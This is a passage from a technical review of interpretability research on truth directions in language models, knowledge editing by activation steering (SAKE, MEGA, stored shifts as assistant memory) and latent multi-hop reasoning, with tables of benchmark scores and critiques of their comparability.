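Any test that measures consequences along a truth direction assumes that the direction means the same thing for different kinds of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) challenged this assumption in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, where they found that a neural-network probe and CCS both failed to generalize in very basic ways. The best-known failure is on sentences containing "not". The experiments used LLaMA-30B, according to the post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

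Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They scored the probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

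| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but the threshold for success was low, since any score above 0.5 counted. Bao and colleagues also used one layer per model, and the choice of layer matters a lot.

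Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, they classified both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

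Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. A general direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not", and a second direction reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Bao and colleagues had tested the base version of this model at layer 12, so some of its failures may come from reading the model during this transition.

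A small example shows why a direction that reverses under negation can't be used to score a negation query. If the general component is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the reversing component is twice as large, a probe trained only on statements without "not" learns a direction proportional to (1, 2).

| Statement | General component | Reversing component | Reading along (1, 2) |
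|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 2 | 3 |

If a model steered to accept "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" correctly infers that "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" is false, the probe gives the second statement a score of 3, which it classifies as true. The test therefore counts a correct inference as a failure, while a model that accepted both statements would pass. Training on equal numbers of statements with and without "not" gives the direction (1, 0), which has the right sign in every row. Schouten and colleagues trained on both the "correct" and the "incorrect" version of each statement, so their directions should largely avoid this problem.

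If a researcher adds the general vector (1, 0) at every statement, it pushes both "in Rome" and "not in Rome" towards true. Adding the reversing vector (0, 1) instead pushes the first towards true and the second towards false. These answers are consistent, but the model would not have inferred anything, which is another reason to steer only the premise.

Even unsteered models handle negation badly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared their answers to prompts with and without a negation that rules out the original answer. Open and commercial models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, and less often when they had been more confident in the original. When they did change it, the new answer was usually of the right kind. A vector that makes a model very sure of "Rome" might therefore make it more likely to complete "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with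 "Rome". A comparison with the in-context ceiling would show whether this error came from the steering or from the model's general weakness with negation.

### Combined statements and added context

Joining statements with "and" or "or" causes less trouble. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs, using Llama-3.1-8B. All four kinds of probe beat chance on both connectives, although on three topics they did noticeably better with "and". Poulis and colleagues found that their probes also transferred well to statements joined with "and".

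The truth directions did not transfer to counting. To judge the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a model only needs to know where the cities are and keep count. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model never has to count with two cities because it can compare the facts directly. Many consequence queries also depend on an intermediate result, so a truth direction learned from simple facts may be of little use for them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* varies the kind of truth instead, with separate sets of factual, logical, fictional, ethical and definitional statements.

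The wording around a statement also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. A vector learned from bare statements may therefore work poorly for steering a prompt that asks a question.

Added context has a similar effect, which *How Context Shapes Truth* measured in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers took the difference between the activations just before a true completion and just before a false one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. They then measured the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers. It was smallest around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones, but never reached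 zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. A steered proposition is usually false, so it is likely to create the same kind of conflict.

These changes in geometry did not consistently match changes in the probability that the model answers "True" or "False", so a shift in a probe's reading is a poor substitute for measuring the model's answers.

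### Reading the model's answers instead

A stronger version of the experiment would have the model answer a question about the hypothesis and would include the swapped labels, unrelated questions and control vectors described earlier. Comparing the model's probabilities before and after steering would also give a graded score.

The question put to the model should be whether the hypothesis is true, not whether it follows from the premise. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) found that models represent validity and plausibility along closely aligned directions, and that adding a vector for either one changed the models' judgments of the other. A truth vector might similarly change the answer to a question about validity without changing what the model takes to be true.

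Researchers have so far run only parts of such a test on newer models. Bao et al. and Poulis et al. read truth directions without steering premises, while the steering in *How Context Shapes Truth* targeted the model's own True and False labels. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to activations in the residual stream and in single attention heads. Steering along probe directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. A vector can change a model's behaviour without making its judgments consistent, so success at changing behaviour doesn't predict the result of an entailment test.

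Llama-2-13B would be a poor choice for the stronger test because its answers hardly depended on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. It gave entailed hypotheses a probability of 0.61 when the premise was called correct and 0.58 when it was called incorrect, so even a vector that perfectly turned "correct" into "incorrect" could have lowered that probability by only about three points. An instruction-tuned model might allow a larger effect. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, which Schouten and colleagues also probed, instruction tuning made the reading of a hypothesis much more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise.

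## Does a steered fact reach the questions that depend on it?

An intervention that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome without any mention of Rome in the prompt has to supply the new location itself, whereas a truth vector does not. Experiments on steering the content of facts have produced seemingly contradictory results. In *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), a steered Llama-2-7B correctly answered 44% of the RippleEdits questions that require a further fact about the new object. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026), two newer steered models used the fact properly in at most 15% of their replies. The experiments differ in where they steer and in whether the researchers supplied the consequences in advance, and these differences matter more than the scores.

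### How SAKE edits a fact

Scialanga and colleagues think that edits generalize badly because most methods fit them to a single prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". SAKE, short for Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing, fits each edit to a large set of prompts instead. Applied to the tower, it would work like this:

1. A language model such as GPT-4 writes 100 paraphrases of the prompt, along with prompts for some of the edit's implications, such as "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". The answer has to come immediately after each prompt.
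2. The researchers run the prompts through the unedited model and record the last layer's activation at the last token. These are the source activations.
3. They put a context before each prompt that makes the same model give the new answer, and record the activations again. For a paraphrase, the context tells the model not to mention Paris and to repeat the sentence with "Rome" in it. These are the target activations.
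4. They fit a map that turns source activations into target activations.
5. When a new question comes in, a scope detector decides whether it concerns the edit. If so, the map replaces the activation at the last token, and the model continues from there.

The map is affine, which means that it multiplies the activation h by a matrix and adds a constant:

m(h) = Ah + b, with
A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2) and b = μ_t − Aμ_s.

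Here μ_s and μ_t are the average source and target activations, and the covariance matrices Σ_s and Σ_t describe how the activations vary around them. The map sends μ_s to μ_t, and the matrix A reshapes the source activations to match the spread of the targets. If A left every activation unchanged, the map would reduce to ordinary steering with the vector μ_t − μ_s. The matrix lets the size and direction of the change depend on the question.

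The scope detector measures the distance between a representation of the new prompt and the centre of the prompts used for fitting. If the distance exceeds a set threshold, the model runs without steering. A question about a consequence of the steered fact may therefore get no steering if it is worded very differently from those prompts.

### Scores on RippleEdits

Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on 885 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects. They compared it with ROME and with activation addition, the method that Turner and colleagues had demonstrated with "Love" and "Hate". For each edit, the activation-addition vector was the difference between one prompt that leads to the new object and one that leads to the old. It used the same scope detector as SAKE. The scores are percentages:

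| Model | Method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 38.6 | 16.7 | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Activation addition | 26.6 | 29.2 | 42.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 50.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Activation addition | 9.6 | 18.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 |
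| Llama-2-7B | SAKE | 44.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 56.9 |

SAKE scored best in every column except relation specificity on Llama-2-7B, where activation addition did slightly better. Even with SAKE, the models correctly answered fewer than 60% of the relation-specificity questions, which the edit should not have affected. The comparison leaves out logical generalization, which had been especially difficult for weight edits of popular facts. It also has no in-context ceiling, because Scialanga and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt only in a separate test.

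Compositionality I is again the most informative column, because a general push towards the inserted object can raise the scores for Compositionality II and subject aliasing. *PropMEND* (2025) found this problem in 31.9% of the RippleEdits propagation questions in its test set, where the answer appears word for word in the edited fact.

Such a push can also cause errors. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Doncic to the Lakers. When someone asks who he plays with, an overfitted model favours "Lakers" over the names of his teammates. The paper's steering method learns a vector from the edited fact and unrelated prompts, but not from the fact's implications, and uses a classifier to decide when to apply it. The method reduced overfitting on nearly all the measures in EVOKE, a benchmark for detecting this problem.

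### Were the consequences taught?

SAKE's Compositionality I scores are weaker evidence of propagation than they would be if its map had been trained on the edited fact alone. For each RippleEdits edit, Scialanga and colleagues also trained the map on implications of the edit: 10 for GPT-2 XL, each with four slightly altered copies of its activation, and about 50 for Llama-2-7B. The average RippleEdits edit has well under 50 test queries.

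Nobody knows how far the two sets overlap. Scialanga and colleagues report no check for overlap, and they print the instructions for writing paraphrases but not those for implications. Some overlap seems likely, because a language model listing what follows from "Prince's sibling is Nicholas Carminowe" could easily include the sibling's profession, which is the benchmark's own example of Compositionality I. The map may therefore have learned some of the test answers directly.

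Supplying implications doesn't guarantee a good score. Scialanga and colleagues also gave ten implications per edit to the weight-editing method MEMIT, which then scored 20.7% on Compositionality I with GPT-2 XL and 17.2% with Llama-2-7B, below ROME with both models. Plain MEMIT scored only 2.5% and 5.8%, but the researchers made all of its edits at once and reset the model after each edit in the version with implications, so the gap can't be attributed to the implications alone.

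A more useful comparison is within SAKE, where Scialanga and colleagues replaced the full map with the constant vector μ_t − μ_s, calculated from the same prompts. With GPT-2 XL, the constant vector scored 47.9% on Compositionality I, close to the full map's 50.0% and far above activation addition's 26.6%, so the richer set of prompts may account for most of SAKE's advantage over activation addition on this model. With Llama-2-7B, the constant vector scored 20.8% and the full map 44.3%. The map's matrix may have helped because it can send different questions to different answers, but the researchers had also fitted it to five times as many implications. Fitting the map to paraphrases alone and retesting it would show how much of its score depends on the implications.

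SAKE's position in the network is another reason to doubt that the model infers the answers. After the map has acted, only one step remains, in which a matrix W turns the activation into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W(Ah + b).

Suppose the question is which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city. By the last layer, the model has already looked up the river using Paris, and h favours "Seine". No later layer can look up the river that runs through Rome, so the map has to turn a state for "Seine" directly into a state for "Tiber". It could have learned this from a supplied implication about the river. It might also make the change if it resembles one it has learned, such as "France" to "Italy". That would be useful generalization, but the model still wouldn't be working out the answer from the tower's new location.

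A separate test, which compared steering with putting the fact in the prompt, is also consistent with a direct effect on the output. For 150 edits from CounterFact, Scialanga and colleagues added text disputing the new answer and asked the model to reconsider. GPT-2 XL still gave the new object in 98.7% of cases with SAKE and 82.0% with activation addition, but in only 4.0% when the fact was in the prompt. They count this robustness as an advantage, which it may be for someone keeping a chatbot up to date. But an intervention that overwrites the final activation would produce the same result however good the objection was, so the test doesn't show that the model holds the fact more firmly.

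### Steering many layers instead of one

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, published in March 2026, chose where to steer by studying how edits work. They applied ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and an in-context method to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, then measured how much each layer's attention and MLP supported the old and new answers. For a component with output c and a possible answer y, the contribution is

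C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h),

where h is the residual stream just before the component adds its output. The difference between C(y) before and after an edit shows how the edit changed that component's role. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers gave the new answer most of its additional support, while attention and MLPs both suppressed the old one.

Their steering method, MEGA, therefore changes the residual stream just after each attention operation, over a range of layers. It uses the same kind of affine map and scope detector as SAKE, but fits the map in a reduced space of 512 dimensions. For RippleEdits, it steered layers 31 to 47 of GPT-2 XL, whose last layer is 47, and layers 13 to 31 of Llama-2-7B, whose last is 31. Cao and colleagues also supplied ten implications per edit. They tested MEGA on 120 of the edits about popular subjects and ran SAKE and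 ROME again on the same ones. The scores are again percentages:

| Model | Method | Direct question | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 45 | 60 | 35 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEGA | 80 | 28 | 45 | 32 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 53 |
| Llama-2-7B | SAKE | 47 | 13 | 24 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 33 |

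MEGA was much better than SAKE at getting the model to state the edited fact, but worse on Compositionality I with both models. With GPT-2 XL, it improved on SAKE in Compositionality II, where the answer is the inserted object. Pushing the model more strongly towards that object would produce the same combination of results.

After editing with SAKE, GPT-2 XL answered the direct question correctly for only 45% of edits but got 60% of the Compositionality I questions right. If it had been deriving the consequences from the edited fact, it would probably have done worse on them than on the fact itself. One possible explanation is that SAKE taught it the implications directly.

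Another is that some of the answers were right without any edit. Cao and colleagues also tried steering only the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL. In five of the settings they tested, this produced the new fact for fewer than 2% of edits, yet the Compositionality I scores ranged from 28% to 42%. MEGA's main version scored 28%, no higher than these settings where almost every edit failed. Some questions may have the same answer before and after the edit, for example if a person's real and invented siblings are both American. Without a score for the unsteered model, readers can't tell how much of any Compositionality I result comes from steering.

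The samples also seem small. For GPT-2 XL, all the Compositionality II scores for steering are exact multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions. The gap between 45% and 35% would then be two questions. The choice of what to steer also made a large difference. When Cao and colleagues steered the whole residual stream in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, the model answered 72% of direct questions and 65% of Compositionality I questions correctly. They kept the attention-based version as their main method because it best matched their analysis of edits. With Llama-2-7B, the whole-stream version scored only 8% on Compositionality I.

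With Llama-2-7B, SAKE scored 44.3% on Compositionality I in the original test, which used about 50 implications per edit, and 13% in the later one, which used ten. With GPT-2 XL, both tests used ten, and SAKE scored 50% originally and 60% later. We would expect this pattern if the original Llama score depended on giving SAKE many of the consequences. But Cao and colleagues also used different edits, had another model write the paraphrases and changed a setting that controls how closely the map fits the data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

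Cao and colleagues' results on CounterFact show how hard it is to insert a fact early enough for the model to use it. When they steered a single layer of GPT-2 XL, layers 0 to 15 had almost no effect on the direct answer. The best setting produced the new object for 19% of edits at layer 25 and 63% at layer 30. Their maps use activations from the last token of the prompt, and attention may not yet have brought the relevant fact there in the early layers. Steering late layers produces the new answer more often but leaves little computation for a second step.

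### A fact stored as an average shift

In October 2026, Jumle tested whether steering could work as a memory for an assistant, without supplying any implications or doing any training. For example, if a user says "My dog's name is Pepper" in one conversation, a stored vector would have to bring that information into a later conversation whose text doesn't contain it.

To store a fact, Jumle ran the model on three ordinary follow-up messages, each with and without the fact before it. The stored shift for each message is

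Δ = Σ w_t (h_t^with − h_t^ref), summed over the message's tokens,

where h_t^ref is the activation without the fact. The weights w_t add up to 1 and are larger where the model was less certain about the next token. Jumle stored each shift under a key, a vector that summarizes the topic of the message. In a later conversation, the model's activations change to

h_t + α g_t M q_t.

Here q_t is the key for the conversation so far, the matrix M returns the shifts stored under similar keys, and α is the steering strength. The gate g_t is 1 if the match is close enough and 0 otherwise. Steering applies to every token where g_t is 1, in layers 20, 21 and 23 of the 24 in Qwen3.5-2B and layers 27, 28 and 31 of the 32 in Qwen3.5-9B.

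The experiment covered 12 facts, including the names of pets and relatives, a job, a home town and a favourite colour. Jumle used direct questions and also prompts that need the fact without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister. A language model judged whether each reply was coherent and used the fact correctly, which Jumle calls clean use. With steering, the highest rate of clean use was 15% for the 2B model and 12% for the 9B model, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt.

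Stronger steering made the word appear more often but didn't help the models use it. At α = 2, 89% of the 2B model's replies and 86% of the 9B model's mentioned the fact without using it cleanly, and most of these replies were repetitive loops. A typical answer to "What's my dog's name?" began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". At lower strengths, the models usually said they didn't know. About 98% of the replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those without steering, so the failures weren't due to steering at the wrong times.

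Jumle also asked balanced pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether the dog is called Pepper and whether it is called Max. Without the fact, the models answered "No" to everything, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. With the fact in the prompt, they reached 0.94. Steering never raised accuracy above 0.50, and at α = 2 it lowered the 2B model's accuracy by 0.15. At the same strength, steering moved the 9B model towards "Yes" by similar amounts whether "Yes" was right or wrong.

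These yes/no questions restate or contradict the stored fact and don't test its consequences. The birthday message is closer to a consequence query, but it mainly requires the model to retrieve a name. The models seldom managed even this, so Jumle's experiment shows that steering rarely achieved direct success and provides little evidence about whether a successfully inserted fact would spread.

### What a fixed vector can keep

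Jumle explains the failure by comparing the vector with what attention does when the fact is in the prompt. For each new question, attention can go back to the sentence about Pepper and fetch what that question needs. A stored shift can't do this because it is an average over earlier messages. In symbols, the effect of a fact on the model's state for a question x is

d(x) = c + e(x),

where c is the same for every question and e(x) depends on the question. Averaging over different messages keeps c but mostly loses e(x).

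For the dog's name, e(x) is the important part. The model should write "Pepper" after "Your dog's name is", answer "Yes" to one question and "No" to another, and not mention the dog in most other sentences. These uses share only the relevance of the word "Pepper", but a preference such as being vegetarian has a similar effect on most questions about food. The account therefore predicts that broad preferences will survive better than facts.

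Jumle tested the account in two ways, first by decoding the stored shifts through the model's output step, layer by layer. The fact's word was among the ten most favoured tokens only in roughly the last sixth of the network. Halfway through, its median rank was about 70,000 out of some 248,000 tokens. The shifts seem to contain a word to produce rather than information that earlier layers could use to work out an answer.

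The other test checked where in the prompt the model got a fact that the user had stated. Jumle ran a prompt in which the dog was called Rocky and replaced the activations at one position with those from a matching prompt about Pepper. This completely switched the model's preference from "Rocky" to "Pepper" when the position was the name, except in late layers, but had no effect when it was the word "dog" in the question. The model was therefore reading the name from the place where the user had stated it. This follow-up used only seven facts and two small models, one of which was not in the main experiment.

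Broad preferences did transfer, though weakly. Jumle scored each reply 1 if its recommendations fitted the preference, −1 if they went against it and 0 if they did neither or the reply was incoherent. At α = 1, steering raised the average score by 0.20 for the 2B model and 0.11 for the 9B model. Putting the preference in the prompt gave averages of 0.72 and 0.81. At α = 2, the main judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent. The effect did not meet the standard Jumle had set in advance, which was to appear at both strengths and clearly exceed the controls. Under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, added later, more replies counted as coherent and the effect did appear at α = 2.

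The account describes the results well, but Jumle presents it as an interpretation, not a proof. The experiment covers one way of building a vector, two models from one family and no human ratings. A constant vector can also have different effects on different questions, since the model adds it to a different activation each time. The constant version of SAKE scored 47.9% on Compositionality I with GPT-2 XL, although some of those answers may have been right without steering. However, a constant vector can't carry separate instructions for each question, while SAKE's matrix can but has to learn them from examples.

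### A dislike recalled as a like

The choice of reference activation strongly affected stored dislikes. For a user who had said "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle calculated the shift by subtracting one of three references: the activations for the opposite statement, that the user is a huge jazz fan; the average activations for eight statements of the same form about other things, such as rock; or the activations for the follow-up message with nothing before it.

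| What Jumle subtracted | Change in score, 2B | Change in score, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Similar statements about other things | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing before the message | −0.25 | −0.31 |

A positive change means that the replies avoided what the user dislikes. Only subtracting the opposite statement had this effect. Subtracting the average of similar statements instead moved the replies in the wrong direction for every dislike tested, seven in the 2B model and eight in the 9B. For example, when asked for music to cook to, the 9B model recommended the jazz musicians Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker.

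This happens because each subtraction cancels what the two statements share. "I can't stand jazz" and "I'm a huge jazz fan" are both about jazz, so their difference is mostly the attitude. "I can't stand jazz" and "I can't stand rock" express the same attitude, so their difference is mostly jazz. Models represent negation weakly, and adding a vector for jazz makes jazz more likely to come up. For positive preferences, the topic and the attitude push in the same direction, and all three methods worked as intended.

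The same thing could happen with a steered proposition. A vector made by comparing "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" with no statement might mainly represent Paris, and so strengthen the belief it was meant to remove. Subtracting "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" instead would be safer.

### Where the new fact enters

If attention has to fetch a fact for each question, the natural place to insert one is at a token that attention will read, in a layer early enough for later layers to use it. ROME does this by editing weights. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) does something similar with steering. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions from information learned in training rather than given in the prompt. For tasks in which a codename stands for a location or a function, the researchers trained a vector and added it to one layer's MLP output, only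 at the codename's tokens. The steered models could then handle kinds of question that were not in the training data. This suggests that a fixed vector can support new conclusions if it activates a concept the model already has, in a place where later layers can use it. Unlike Jumle's shifts, these vectors were trained, so the position of the steering may not be the only reason they worked.

Steering can also leave the content in the prompt and control only whether the model uses it. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of vectors, one that makes the model adopt a note in its prompt and one that makes it keep its own answer. Without the note, the steered Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 1.7% of reworded CounterFact questions, about the same as with no steering. Zhao and colleagues didn't train these vectors to hold facts, so this result doesn't show that vectors can't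 hold them.

Their test on 600 MQuAKE questions gives a useful idea of what Qwen3-8B can do when the new fact is available as text:

| What the model receives | Chained questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| Weight edit alone | 5.5% |
| Note in the prompt | 69.0% |
| Note and the vector for adopting it | 69.3% |
| Note and both vectors, chosen by relevance | 62.2% |
| Note and weight edit | 76.8% |

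The note contains only the edited facts, so the model still has to combine them with what it learned in training. Steering towards adopting the note hardly changed the score, but choosing between the two vectors lowered it. Chained questions don't name the bridge entity, so the system could treat a note about that entity as irrelevant and suppress it.

### Which numbers are comparable

The three main studies of steered content differ in almost every respect that matters for a propagation test:

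| Study | What it adds | Where it acts | Implications supplied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scialanga and colleagues | A fitted map for each fact | Last layer, last token | 10 or about 50 | Compositionality I: 50.0% and 44.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Fitted maps for each fact | Middle or late layers through to the last | 10 | Compositionality I: 28% and 7% |
| Jumle | An untrained average shift | Three late layers, every token with an open gate | None | Clean use: at most 15% and 12% |

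SAKE's scores can be compared with those for ROME and activation addition in the same experiment because the edits and questions were the same. The comparison with SAKE's constant-vector version is even better because the prompts were also the same. Scores from the original test and the later one aren't interchangeable, and neither set can be compared directly with the ROME scores that Cohen and colleagues reported, which came from a different selection of edits and questions.

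None of the Compositionality I scores can serve as a propagation rate. Scialanga and colleagues report no direct success rate for the RippleEdits edits. Cao and colleagues report one but give no score for the unsteered model. Their in-context method, which put 16 worked examples before each question, scored only 9% with GPT-2 XL and 6% with Llama-2-7B. It got no more than 5% of the subject-aliasing questions right, even though the answer was in the prompt. Its scores are therefore a poor estimate of the in-context ceiling.

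Jumle's 15% and 96% can be compared because they come from the same model, prompts and judge, and the gap between them shows that the shift delivered little of the available information. They can't be compared directly with SAKE's 44%, because they measure how often free-form replies used a stored detail. SAKE's figure measures how often the model correctly completed short phrases about popular subjects, often after the map had learned from related examples.

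## When does steering the middle step change a multi-hop answer?

Much of the trouble steered facts have with two-step questions may come from the layer where the vector acts. To name the river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's city without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to find the city in one layer and look up its river in a later one. A vector that supplies "Rome" after the second lookup comes too late to change the model's answer. Researchers can study this timing by replacing the bridge entity, here the city, while the model works on the question.

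### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such a replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

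The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features take the place of the MLP neurons. Features are units that often stand for recognizable concepts. The researchers grouped related features and traced how the groups affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. Together, these made "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also directly activated the features that promote "Austin", without going through the Texas features.

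They then checked this account in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features that promote a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

To swap Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also changed the answer, but those that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt.

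The word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt, so the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin" and the swap outweighed it. On a question with a stronger shortcut, the same swap might not change the answer, even if the model also computes it in two steps.

California features might also promote "Sacramento" directly, without any lookup. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that helps rule this out. Each prompt contained worked examples that paired either cities with capitals or universities with calling codes, and an unstated country linked the two items in each pair. The researchers copied the output of a small group of attention heads from a university prompt into a city prompt. The model then shifted towards the capital of the university's country, not its calling code, so the copied output represented the country and the model itself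 went from country to capital.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The Texas swap shows that changing the middle step can change the answer, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

### How often is there a middle step?

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps in 45,595 prompts, using three sizes of LLaMA-2. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They took the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", passed it through the model's output step and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". If the model does the first hop, this log-probability should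 be higher than when the prompt names "Thriller" instead. It was higher in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance.

To test the second hop in a small steering experiment, the researchers changed the activation to raise the score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This is about how often two independent effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42).

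Results differed greatly between question types, which the averages don't show. For up to 23% of the types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Yang and colleagues point out that if a model has stored the answer to the whole question as a separate fact, editing the fact about the singer can't change that answer. Steering that fact would have the same problem.

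In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude stored answers. They started with 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped any question that a model still answered correctly with either the song or the word "performer" removed.

They then used a method called Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe what the activation represents. They looked for Lennon at the end of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable. On the questions it failed, the model knew both facts separately but couldn't combine them.

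| Model (number of layers) | Bridge, correct questions | Answer, correct questions | Bridge, failed questions | Answer, failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |

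In every model, the bridge became readable before the answer on average. The averages include only cases that Patchscopes could read, and it found the bridge in just 41% to 78% of cases.

Yang and colleagues' signal for the bridge in LLaMA-2 7B peaked much later, at layer 31. They measured how strongly an activation promotes the bridge's name as the next word, whereas Patchscopes tests whether the model can recover the entity from the activation. Activations can represent Stevie Wonder many layers before they would make the model say his name.

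### A bridge that arrives too late

The order in the table suggests why a model can know two facts and still fail to chain them. The second lookup happens in later layers, which may not hold the second fact. If the bridge appears late, even fewer layers remain for that lookup.

In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge became readable three layers later on failed questions than on correct ones. Biran and colleagues also tested when important information moved from the end of the first-hop phrase to the last token, by blocking attention between the two a few layers at a time and by other methods. On average, they first detected this movement around layer 10 for correct questions and layer 7 for failed ones. On failed questions, the information may therefore have moved before the model had computed the bridge.

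This pattern doesn't hold in LLaMA 2 13B or Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions. Patchscopes found the right answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of failed cases, so some failures may occur after the second lookup.

Biran and colleagues tested the timing explanation with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and record the activation at one token in a later layer.
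2. Run the same prompt again, and insert that activation at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue and generate its answer.

The inserted activation comes from the same prompt, so it only gives the model more layers to work with and adds no outside information about Lennon or Ono. Depending on the model and token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions. For LLaMA 3 8B, the figures were 39% at the end of the first-hop phrase and 47% at the last token.

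These rates are upper limits. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a question counted as a success if any one pair worked, so some of the successes may be due to luck. But patches into the highest layers didn't work, as the timing explanation predicts.

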